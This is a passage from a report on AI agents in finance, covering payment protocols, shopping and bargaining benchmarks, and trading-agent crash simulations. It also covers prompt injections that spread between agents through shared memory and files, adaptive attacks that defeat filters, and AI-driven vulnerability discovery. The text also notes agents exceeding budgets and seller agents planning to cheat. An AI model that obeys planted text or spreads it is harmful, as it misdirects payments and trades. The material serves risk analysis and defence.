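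AP2 treats any agent that runs on an LLM as a potential attacker, yet one of its safeguards relies on the agent to follow a rule. To stop an agent from buying several pairs of shoes with one open mandate, AP2 forbids it to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. A shop can't tell from its own records whether the agent has already used the mandate elsewhere. The bank is more likely than the shop to notice, provided both payments go through it. Researchers have begun to study the reuse of mandates, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026).

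### Approved agents and wallet signatures

The card network Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to help shops tell approved shopping agents from unknown bots. Visa vets each agent and issues it a key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs its requests to the shop, and the shop checks the signature against Visa's directory. Each signature is valid only for a limited time, so a thief who copies one can't use it later, according to Finextra's *The role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce*. An agent's listing in the directory doesn't show whether the customer asked for a particular purchase.

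The x402 protocol, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, suits small payments between programs. When an agent requests some data, the server replies with a price and the web's status code for "payment required", 402, which gives the protocol its name. The agent signs a cryptocurrency payment with its wallet's key and repeats the request. The signature proves only that someone with the key authorised the payment. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) describes an "authority gap" between wallet signatures and commerce mandates. Unless another rule limits it, an agent that holds the key can spend everything in the wallet. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Ling and colleagues) sets out the security rules that x402 payments should satisfy and confirms violations in official software kits and live services.

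### What a valid signature does not prove

Suppose the customer wanted shoes for running on roads, and the agent bought trail shoes for £92. Every signature is valid and the price is within the limit, but the shoes are wrong. AP2 explicitly does not cover how an agent works out what its user wants. A more detailed mandate would help, but a customer who has to specify the size, width, surface, colour and delivery date gains little from using an agent.

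A signature also doesn't prove that nobody deceived the agent. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) notes that the schemes AP2, x402 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent authenticate parties or link documents but do not check what the merchant writes. If a product page contains invented reviews or a prompt injection, the agent may choose the wrong product and sign for it with a genuine key, losing up to the £100 limit.

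### How well agents choose

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents' choices in a test market built by Microsoft. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 simulated businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. An order satisfied the customer only if it included every requested item and feature. A customer who wanted food with an average price of $20 valued the right order at $40. Paying $18 for the right meal left them $22 better off, while paying $15 for a meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they wanted left them $15 worse off.

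When agents had to find businesses through a keyword search, those running on leading 2025 models did better than a rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. When agents received the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, though the search had already narrowed their options to those three.

Longer lists of search results led to worse choices. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it can do. Most agents contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, no matter how long the list was.

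The agents also preferred whichever offer arrived first, choosing it 60–100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was sometimes smaller. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, or about 4.5 times as often.

The cost of this preference to customers is less clear. In a companion test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical. If the three offers were also identical, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first. But an agent that pays before the other offers arrive can't know whether they are better. Merchants that deal with such agents also have more reason to reply quickly than to cut prices.

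Some businesses in the simulation lied in their descriptions. They invented awards, claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, warned of food poisoning at competitors or planted prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

Ordinary sales talk may still affect agents. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered shopping accuracy by 18.5–24.5% for every model tested. Bansal and colleagues, however, found that the leading models mostly ignored such claims. The difference may come from the task, because their agents could check whether a restaurant served the right dish and had parking, whereas agents are more likely to rely on popularity when quality is hard to judge.

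*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures marketing cues by the price increase they can offset. If a badge makes an agent as likely to buy shoes at £96 as it would be at £92 without the badge, the badge is worth £4 to the seller. The agents responded to only some cues, and their responses were partly shared across models, so wording that works on one customer's agent may work on many. They also strongly favoured options that came first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, measures a model's preferences only after checking that the model is not just following the order of the options.

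Reputation may not keep sellers' agents honest either. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that in one simulated market where reputation was the only safeguard, every seller agent planned to cheat near the end. These were intentions that the researchers elicited, not completed frauds. Most real shops also don't know which sale will be their last, although a fraudster who plans to abandon an account does.

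### How well agents bargain

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

Weaker models got worse deals. When they bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, they paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from a copy of itself, and when they sold to it, they received 7–14% less. These are differences in price, and the percentage effect on profit can be far larger. If a seller has costs of $80 and would otherwise have sold for $94, a 14% lower price removes almost all of its $14 profit.

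Some buyer agents exceeded their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 12% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6%, and the more capable GPT-4.1 and o3 in 2–3%. But the experiment relied on the models to obey their instructions and had no separate control to block a purchase. A fixed rule that compares the price with the budget would have stopped all these purchases.

A fixed rule can't stop an agent from overpaying within its budget. Some agents with generous budgets revealed them when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Average discounts were also nearly 9 percentage points smaller with large budgets than with small ones. Part of this gap arises because a buyer that keeps to a budget below the retail price can only complete discounted deals. Still, a customer who hopes to pay £80 should probably not give the agent a limit of £100, and certainly should not let it spend the whole account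 balance.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still differ widely. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargained with simulated suppliers. Accepting the opening quote earned a score of 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60, but no model got suppliers down to their cost. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models did better as sellers than as buyers, which puts customers at a disadvantage if both sides use the same model.

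Models that settled quickly in *TERMS-Bench* tended to capture less of the available gain, so an agent may serve the person or firm it represents better by holding out. But delay can shrink the total gain the two sides share. In simulated supply-chain talks, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that agents reached a deal 98–99% of the time, taking about three rounds on average, while ideally rational bargainers would have needed one or two. The agents achieved about 95% of the possible joint gain before losses from delay, but only about 66% after them.

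In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees for a week and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, some people's agents used a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, a large difference when the median price was $12.

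The employees didn't seem to notice, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 who had each model once as their agent in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. We would expect the same outside the experiment, because customers see the deal they got and not the one a better agent would have got. But these were colleagues trading among themselves, with little reason to exploit one another.

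One employee's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. A price limit would not have prevented this, nor would a mandate that allowed snowboards.

### An agent that manages a bank's payments

In systems for large payments between banks, such as the UK's CHAPS, each payment settles individually and immediately, so the paying bank needs the full amount at that moment. It can borrow from the central bank against collateral, but this is costly, so banks often delay less urgent payments until they can fund them with incoming payments from other banks.

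In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model three small versions of this problem and ran each ten times. In the simplest, a bank has $10 and two pending payments of $1 each, and may later have to make an urgent payment of $10. The model held back both small payments in every run, even when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5%, a version that was also run ten times. Aldasoro and Desai treat this as sensible caution, but it could be excessive, since the prompt didn't give the cost of a delay.

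In the next problem, the bank has $10 and two queued payments, of $1 and $2. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 and a 50% chance of then having to make an urgent $10 payment. In nine runs, the model paid only the $1. Paying only the $2 would have cleared more of the queue without adding risk, because either way the bank could cover the urgent payment only if the incoming $2 arrived.

In the last problem, the model had to decide how much money to set aside for a day with a $5 payment and probably an urgent $10 payment. Two incoming payments of $5 were each 99% likely. The model chose $5 in eight runs. If incoming money can be used in the period it arrives, this is the cheapest of the obvious options. Its expected cost is about 8 cents, compared with 15 cents for setting aside $10 and at least 20 cents for setting aside nothing. But in the published summary of its reasoning, the model estimated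 the chance of having to borrow at about 0.045%, assuming that both incoming payments would have to fail. One failure is enough if the urgent payment arises, so the chance is about 1.8%, or 40 times higher. The mistake didn't change the answer here, but it could if borrowing were much more expensive.

All three problems involve a single bank, and Aldasoro and Desai leave interactions between banks' agents to later work. Suppose two banks face the simplest problem at the same time, and each owes its two $1 payments to the other. Each still has $10 whether both pay or both wait, so if both wait, they gain nothing and four payments are late. But neither can be sure that the other will pay. If both use the same model, they will probably both wait, as o3 did in every run. With many banks, each could end up waiting for money that the others are holding back, which is known as gridlock.

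Some payment systems, including CHAPS, can match payments that banks owe one another and settle them together, which would help in this example. Nobody has shown whether AI agents would use this feature well, or how they would behave when several banks really are short of money.

### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose the customer with the trail shoes wants the £92 back. The customer's instruction may have been vague, the agent may have misread it, or the merchant's page may have been misleading. AP2's mandates and receipts can show what each party approved, but they don't determine who should bear the loss. They could even weaken the customer's case, because UK customers can generally reclaim payments they didn't authorise, and a valid mandate is evidence that the customer authorised this one.

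UK regulators say that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy, but this is clearer for a bank's own agent than for one that a customer brings. Providers of general AI tools may be outside financial regulation altogether. GoCardless's *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reports that the FCA's *Mills Review* found that around a quarter of UK consumers trust such tools for financial advice, and that many of them don't know they can't complain or claim compensation through the normal channels. GoCardless sells regulated payment services, so it benefits if people worry about this gap. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that Sheldon Mills, who led the review, has asked the government to examine whether tools such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under the FCA's rules.

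Competing protocols add to the uncertainty. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* compares four of them, AP2, x402, MPP and ACP, and each handles transactions differently. Visa says it is working with Coinbase to make its scheme compatible with x402. If a purchase starts under one protocol and the payment goes through another, a bank may not receive the records it needs to settle a dispute.

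### Which agents will banks accept?

A bank has good reason to refuse agents it can't identify. Infobae reports that large banks have detected AI assistants trying to operate in customers' accounts. If a customer gives an agent their password, the bank may see only what looks like an ordinary login. The FCA's November expectations leave room for banks to refuse unidentified agents. Shops can similarly use Visa's directory to admit listed agents and block the rest.

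Such limits protect customers from careless or malicious agents, but they can also protect banks from competition. A bank that blocks outside agents stops them from moving customers' savings to a better rate elsewhere. A list of approved agents raises the same concern if the company that keeps it also offers its own agent.

The *Mills Review* points out that UK payment rules assume a person approves each transaction, according to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026). The Treasury has promised a "trust framework" that covers legal liability, ways to identify agents and authentication between machines. In a consultation on payment regulation that ran from 14 July to 6 October 2026, it also asked how the rules on authentication, consent and liability should adapt to agents (A&O Shearman, *Modernising UK Payments*, 2026).

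The UK government has decided to remove the requirements for "strong customer authentication" from legislation so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. These requirements generally make customers prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone, which is difficult if the customer is asleep when their agent pays. The EU plans to put its equivalent conduct rules into a regulation, according to BCLP's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026), so the UK may find it easier than the EU to change its rules as agents develop.

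The official timetable pointed to a Treasury response in the last quarter of 2026 and a new regime by the end of 2028. Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* (2026) called the first date ambitious and said the second might slip.

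## How does a corrupted message spread from one agent to others?

A bank that accepts a customer's agent is also exposed to whatever that agent has read. In the shoe purchase, a prompt injection (planted text that the agent takes as an instruction) could cost the customer at most the £100 limit. The damage can go further inside a firm, where one agent's output is another agent's input, so planted text can reach agents that never open an outside document.

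### Why agents obey text they should only read

An LLM receives its owner's instructions, the user's request and the document it is working on as one stream of text. Training makes it favour the owner's instructions, but no fixed rule inside the model separates an instruction from a sentence in a document that looks like one. An ordinary accounting program doesn't have this weakness, because it only copies the words of an invoice into a field.

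The first attacks were blunt commands addressed to any AI that read the page. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on employees, with a plausible business reason for the request. One such attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, filters meant to separate malicious text from harmless text usually miss these attacks, because they have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context. In December 2025 the company wrote that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

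A malicious document does little harm if the agent reading it can't act on it. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) singles out agents that process untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and can act externally. An attacker who gets such an agent to read their text can use its access rights without stealing a password.

Measured success rates vary widely. Wang and Saxena cite results from a test called LivePI, in which planted instructions succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adaptive attacks, which attackers refine after each failure, reached 63% against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.05% of the time against direct attacks from GPT-Red, an in-house attacking model that OpenAI had also used to train GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red still misled a live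 agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

### One invoice, four systems

Suppose a fraudster emails a firm an invoice in a real supplier's name, falsely stating that the supplier has changed banks. A document-reading agent summarises the invoice and saves the new account number in shared memory, a store of notes that all the firm's agents can search. While preparing the week's payments, an analyst agent finds the note, which now looks like an internal record. The analyst agent puts the account number on the payment list, and a payment agent asks the bank to send the money.

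Only the first agent read anything from outside the firm. The others handled the payment correctly, given what the firm's own records showed. Wang and Saxena call this "propagation without compromise". A false note about a company's accounts could spread the same way and lead a trading agent to sell that company's shares.

In an infection, by contrast, the planted text makes each agent copy it into whatever that agent writes next, so any agent that reads the output can spread the text further. A firm can look for infected agents and isolate them, but that doesn't help with the false account number, because the analyst agent and the payment agent are both working normally.

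### When the spread grows

Suppose each affected agent passes an infectious message to c others, and each recipient accepts it and passes it on with probability p. One agent affects R = c × p others on average. With c = 4 and p = 0.3, R = 1.2, so the expected number of newly affected agents grows by a fifth each round. Starting from one agent, the expected total after ten rounds is about 32.

If screening halves p, R falls to 0.6. The expected total, including the first agent, is then

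1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents.

Even when R is 1.2, the message may die out by chance, with probability q. This happens only if each of the four readers either rejects the message or accepts it and starts a chain that itself dies out, so q = (1 − p + pq)^c, which is about 0.6 here. A single message therefore keeps spreading only about 40% of the time, but an attacker who sends three independent messages has nearly an 80% chance that at least one does.

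Wang and Saxena apply the same model to the LivePI results. At Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 10.7%, a message with ten readers has an R of 1.07 and a 14% chance of starting an outbreak. With twenty readers, the chance is 85%. These are upper estimates, since an agent that follows a planted instruction may still fail to pass it on. If a firm halves p but doubles the number of readers, R stays the same.

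Real networks break the model's assumptions in several ways:

- The model never runs out of new readers. In a firm with 30 agents, later copies increasingly reach agents that already have the message, and R falls.
- It gives every agent the same c, although one widely read report may reach more agents than a hundred private notes.
- It treats each acceptance as a separate roll of the dice, but copies of one model tend to accept or reject the same message together.
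- It keeps p constant, while agents summarise and paraphrase, which can wear the message down at each step.
- It lets each agent pass the message on once, whereas a stored file can go on reaching new readers for months.

The third assumption matters most for screening. A filter might halve p by catching every copy of half the possible messages and none of the rest. An attacker who can test messages against the filter will then send only those that get through, so R will stay at 1.2.

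*AgentWorm* (2026) projects from simple assumptions that an attack would end up affecting about 95% of a network, even with the most resistant model. It assumes that every agent has five contacts per cycle and takes attack success rates of 40% to 84% from its tests, which puts R between 2.0 and 4.2. It also assumes that each affected agent has a 5% chance of being clean again after each cycle, so agents stay affected for 20 cycles on average. The 95% figure is not a count of observed infections.

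### What infection experiments have found

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), an early experiment, used chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent opened an email, PDF or web page, and the rest refined its answer. When agents saw only part of the message history, planted text that didn't copy itself often failed to get past the second agent. Self-copying text could take over the whole chain, though about 20% less often than when all agents shared the full history. Attacks succeeded more often overall on GPT-4o, the stronger model. It was better at ignoring the planted text, but when it followed the text, it copied it more accurately.

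Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of agents that chatted in random pairs. In a town of 50, the infection spread from one agent to all the others in about 11 rounds. This worked only because the planted text inflated the score that the memory system used to choose which memories to retrieve. Without the inflated score, the infection died out after about three rounds. Which memories a firm's shared system retrieves may therefore matter as much as how well its models resist planted text.

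*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested newer models in a setting closer to office work. Each person had a private assistant with its own memory. The assistants never messaged each other and only read and wrote files that their users shared. The researchers planted text in one file and ran 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, twice per model. An infected assistant saved the attacker's goal to memory and sent the files it wrote to the attacker's web service, which inserted a fresh copy of the planted text into them. This kept the text from degrading as assistants paraphrased it.

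| Model | Chance of adopting the goal after reading an infected file | Share of assistants that adopted it | Runs with a chain of at least four assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 76% |

Clean assistants accepted the goal so often that the main limit on its spread was how rarely they read an infected file. Depending on the model, only 18–55% of the files they read contained the goal.

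In larger simulations with 30 assistants, the early R was between 1.3 and 2.1, well below most of *AgentWorm*'s range. More than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted, directly or indirectly, for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Wiping an assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, because the next infected file can restart it.

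The 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna is far higher than the 0.05% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family. Part of the gap comes from what each test counted. Some of the planted goals were harmless, such as a preference for a brand of cola, and an assistant might well save those to memory even if it would refuse to move money. The attack on Luna was also expensive to develop, taking 4,002 trial jobs, and the team stopped working on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. However, OpenAI's figure measures resistance to an attacker the model had trained against, and a patient new attacker may succeed much more often.

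Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) give a calmer assessment in *Mind Viruses*, calling the risk "real but currently limited". They put one agent with a belief to spread into a team of six coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not adopt a belief in AI supremacy, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did. Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, spread more easily. When the message had to pass through one agent to reach the rest, it usually failed at the second step. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune.

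The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they developed their attacks under different conditions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* kept revising its attack until it survived the second step, and had an outside service to repair it. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly evolved their messages in teams where the first agent could reach everyone directly. An attacker trying to reach agents deep inside a firm would optimise the message to survive being passed along several times.

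None of these experiments took place in a working financial firm. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It also cites a report by OpenAI that self-copying injections emerged while it was training its models to resist attacks, but that they affected only simulated tools.

### Safeguards on paper and in code

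A trading agent can spread harm without copying any text, because its orders move a price that other agents read. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena asked how well published trading agents would handle false information and sudden price falls. They screened 127 papers, selected 15 designs that make trading decisions, and rated each on nine measures. They then checked the code of the seven designs whose code had been released.

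Fourteen of the 15 designs read news. None of the papers describes both recording where a news item came from and checking it against a second source. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for an LLM either, and TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. Four of the measures concern how a design copes with a crash. No design got full marks on any of them, and 39 of the 60 ratings were the lowest possible. (A low rating means that the paper doesn't describe the safeguard. A running system may still have it.)

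Some safeguards are missing from the code, switched off or not enforced. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss (an order that sells once the price falls to a set level), but its code contains neither. FinMem's cautious mode is in the code but switched off. In TradingAgents, the LLM can fill in a stop-loss price, but nothing enforces it. None of the seven releases has a stop-loss or position limit that operates outside the LLM.

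The released code also contains ways for a corrupted message to spread. Four releases save memories without checking them. In StockAgent, anything one agent posts on a shared forum is added unfiltered to every other agent's instructions for the next day. ContestTrade and FinRobot run LLM-written code directly on the operator's computer. The same LLM reads news text, so an attacker could plant a headline that leads it to run the attacker's code there.

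No release can place an order, because these are research prototypes that only produce decisions or test them on past prices. The danger arises when someone connects one to a brokerage account without adding the missing limits. The code auditor was an LLM, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its three runs agreed on 89% of ratings, but it had seen the researchers' ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its own.

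### From one headline to a crash

To measure the effect of the missing safeguards, Wang and Saxena first tested how three LLMs trade. They gave each model the same 108 descriptions of a stock and a holding of 300 shares three times. Half included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of those cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them, nearly always the entire holding.

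The models' scepticism was inconsistent. When shown the false 2013 tweet with President Obama's name replaced by his title, Luna nearly always held its shares and usually wrote that the report needed confirmation, while Gemini sold in 96% of cases. With the original name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers identified the hoax. Gemini seems to have recalled the event rather than assessed the claim, which would not help it detect a new false report.

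The simulated market had one stock worth $100 a share, buyers who stepped in when it got cheap, and agents that traded the way the LLMs had. Each agent made one trading decision every four minutes. The fake headline by itself lowered the price by 0.1%. In a typical run with 400 DeepSeek agents, their sales pushed the price down to about $91 over the next four minutes. It recovered within minutes as buyers returned. Someone who had bet on a fall beforehand would have profited without breaking into any agent.

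The market crashed, with the price falling by at least 5%, in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300. R has no role here because the headline reaches nearly every agent in one step. Whether the market crashes depends on how many shares the agents sell before buyers can absorb them, and on when the agents act. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 did so in 97%.

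Wang and Saxena then added safeguards. Requiring a second source stopped the headline crash completely, but if the rule failed for half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. A rule that froze new orders after a sharp fall, without consulting an LLM, cut the average deepest fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%. It also caused needless halts, about 0.6 per calm hour with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 with Gemini agents.

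Stop-losses made price falls much worse. When every agent sold automatically after a 3% loss, each wave of sales triggered the next, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. A limit that stopped a losing agent from trading, but left it holding its shares, did not have this effect. Limit Up-Limit Down, the trading pause US exchanges use for individual shares, never started in 300 runs with the fake headline, because it compares the price with a recent average, which was also falling.

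### What each defence stops

A firm can interrupt a corrupted message at several points, and something gets past every defence.

| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A misled document reader sending money or contacting unknown addresses | False statements it passes on as part of its job | Agents can do less, and staff handle more exceptions |
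| Separating data from instructions | Planted commands | False facts, and commands written to defeat the separation | Agents handle free text less flexibly |
| Message provenance | Outside claims that look like internal records | Lies from a trusted source, or one an attacker has hacked | Every summary must carry its sources, and confirmation takes time |
| Execution boundary | Payments and trades outside fixed limits | Harmful actions within the limits | The rules need upkeep and block some legitimate actions |

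The simplest way to separate data from instructions is to label the text. Lee and Tiwari found that labelling messages from other agents cut the success of attacks by only 5%. Marking the messages with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after they adapted the attack. Using both defences stopped every attack they tried, but they wrote those attacks by hand, and automated ones might be more successful.

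In a stricter design, the model that reads an invoice can return only an account number, an amount and a date, and the model that plans the payment never sees the original text. A planted command can't fit into these fields, but the first model could still pass on a false account number, so this design would not have protected the firm in the invoice example.

A provenance note saying "from an email, unconfirmed" would have helped there if it had followed the account number onto the payment list. JPMorganChase wants similar labels that travel with data and state what it is, how sensitive it is and what uses are allowed. But a label naming a trusted source doesn't guarantee that the message is true. Wang and Saxena point out that the four real hoaxes they replayed came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so checking only the source's name would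 probably have let them all through.

Firms can also screen what agents save to memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested an off-the-shelf classifier, which caught every infected memory from the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. The classifier may not do as well against attackers who adapt to it. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Blocking connections to unapproved outside addresses is probably more dependable against the attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, because it cuts off the service that repairs the planted text.

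JPMorganChase says it matches safeguards to what an agent can do. Confined agents that only read get lighter controls, while those that combine untrusted input, sensitive data and authority to act need continuous enforcement. The bank wants controls to operate when an action is executed and to leave records that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also warns that individually authorised actions can combine into an outcome nobody intended, as in the invoice example. The bank's own account mixes description with recommendation and includes no test results or incident figures.

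OpenAI takes a similar position, comparing an agent to a customer-service employee who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie to that employee, so the employer caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a comparable check for when an attack causes it to try to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

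Execution boundaries protect money best because they work even if nobody recognises the attack. If the firm's payment system accepts only accounts that an employee has confirmed by phoning the supplier, the fraudulent payment fails. But the false account number stays in shared memory until someone traces it back to the invoice and deletes it.

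## What changes when AI systems attack financial institutions and their suppliers?

Paying only accounts confirmed by phone protects a firm from false invoices, but not from an attacker who breaks into its payment system and edits the list of confirmed accounts. Such a break-in usually starts with a stolen password or a software flaw, and AI models have become much better at finding flaws. The best-documented effect so far is a surge in work to fix these flaws, which carries its own risks.

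### Finding faults faster than anyone can repair them

A vulnerability is a software fault that lets someone do something the owner meant to forbid. If a defender finds it before an attacker does, the software's maker can issue a patch to fix it. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate.

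A bank that learns of a possible software fault has to rule out a false alarm, judge how serious the fault is, work out which of its systems contain it, and then write, test and install a fix. If a bank can fix 60 faults a week and receives 50 reports, it keeps up. If AI doubles the reports to 100 and nothing else changes, the backlog grows by 40 a week and passes 2,000 within a year.

Issuing a patch also helps attackers, because they can work backwards from it to the fault it repairs. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave this as a reason why firms must install patches quickly. If a bank takes a month to install a patch, it is exposed during that month to a fault that has become easier to find.

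### Why faster repair can cause outages

Any patch to working software can break something. Suppose a bank installs 1,000 patches a year and 0.2% cause an outage. It can expect two outages a year. If it has to install 5,000 and tests each one less, so that 0.5% cause an outage, it can expect 25.

Cutting the testing may still be the right decision. Suppose a break-in would cost the bank 100 times as much as an outage, and one more day of testing lowers the chance of an outage from 0.5% to 0.2%. The extra day reduces the expected cost of outages by 0.3% of the cost of one outage. If the chance of a break-in through the unpatched fault is 0.001% that day, waiting has an expected cost of 100 × 0.001% = 0.1% of an outage, so the bank should test. If AI raises that chance tenfold, the expected cost of waiting rises to 1%, and the bank should install the patch at once. It will then have more outages,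 but lower expected losses overall than if it had kept testing.

The Bank of England's July report describes three scenarios, ranging from one in which defenders stay ahead to one in which the backlog of known faults rises sharply. In all three, the Bank expects much more frequent patching, which would bring more errors and a higher risk of disruption.

### One update, many firms

Faulty updates from shared suppliers have already caused common-cause failures. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update called for 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one (Khaleej Times, *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?*, 2026). The update changed how the software detected threats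 rather than repairing a vulnerability, but a rushed patch could fail in the same way.

Suppose ten banks each use a different supplier, and each supplier has an independent 1% chance of a severe failure in a given year. The chance that five or more of the banks are hit in the same year is about one in 40 million. If all ten share one supplier, the chance that all ten are hit together is 1%. The average number of failures per bank is the same in both cases. A big supplier may well be more reliable than ten small ones. If its chance of failure is 0.5%, each bank is better off using it, but there is still a one in 200 chance each year that all ten are hit at once.

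Cloud outages in 2026 were a milder example. On 12 November a fault at Microsoft disrupted Outlook, Teams and other office services for more than 12 hours. Some trading firms reported delays, and a European bond repurchase had to be halted, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*. Financial firms that check trade details by email had to telephone instead, which left more work for the staff who settle them (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026)). One estimate put insured losses across all industries at $300–500 million.

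Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade and ruled out a cyberattack or a failure of AI systems. The fault was a common cause, but the recovery partly resembled a cascade. Some restored servers stopped responding again when traffic returned, because a process that sets up secure connections could not keep up. According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported problems with the connectors that link their products to Microsoft's services. A bank's AI agent that reads email through one of these connectors would have lost access along with the staff.

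An interruption is more dangerous when money is in transit. If a shop's connection fails just after it requests a payment, the shop can't tell whether the payment went through. An AI agent that takes a missing reply to mean the payment failed may pay twice. Between banks, the problem is a shortage of cash. Oakes, a member of the FPC, has described how an outage can strain liquidity by disrupting payments and settlement. An outage that stops one large bank from sending payments could cause the gridlock described earlier.

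A tracker run by the company Control Plane lists 18 major outages at four large cloud and internet companies between January and 10 November 2026, and 62 since the start of 2020. The 2026 count is more than twice the annual average for the previous six years, though the tracker may have become more thorough. AI is not an obvious cause. The causes listed for three Azure outages are a power or cooling failure, a software bug and a lightning strike. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank said the recent Microsoft and Google outages showed why financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software.

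An attacker who breaks into a shared supplier could deliberately cause the same sort of disruption and time it to do the most harm. The supplier might also have to shut down a working service as a precaution, which would still be an outage for its customers.

### How well can AI models attack a network?

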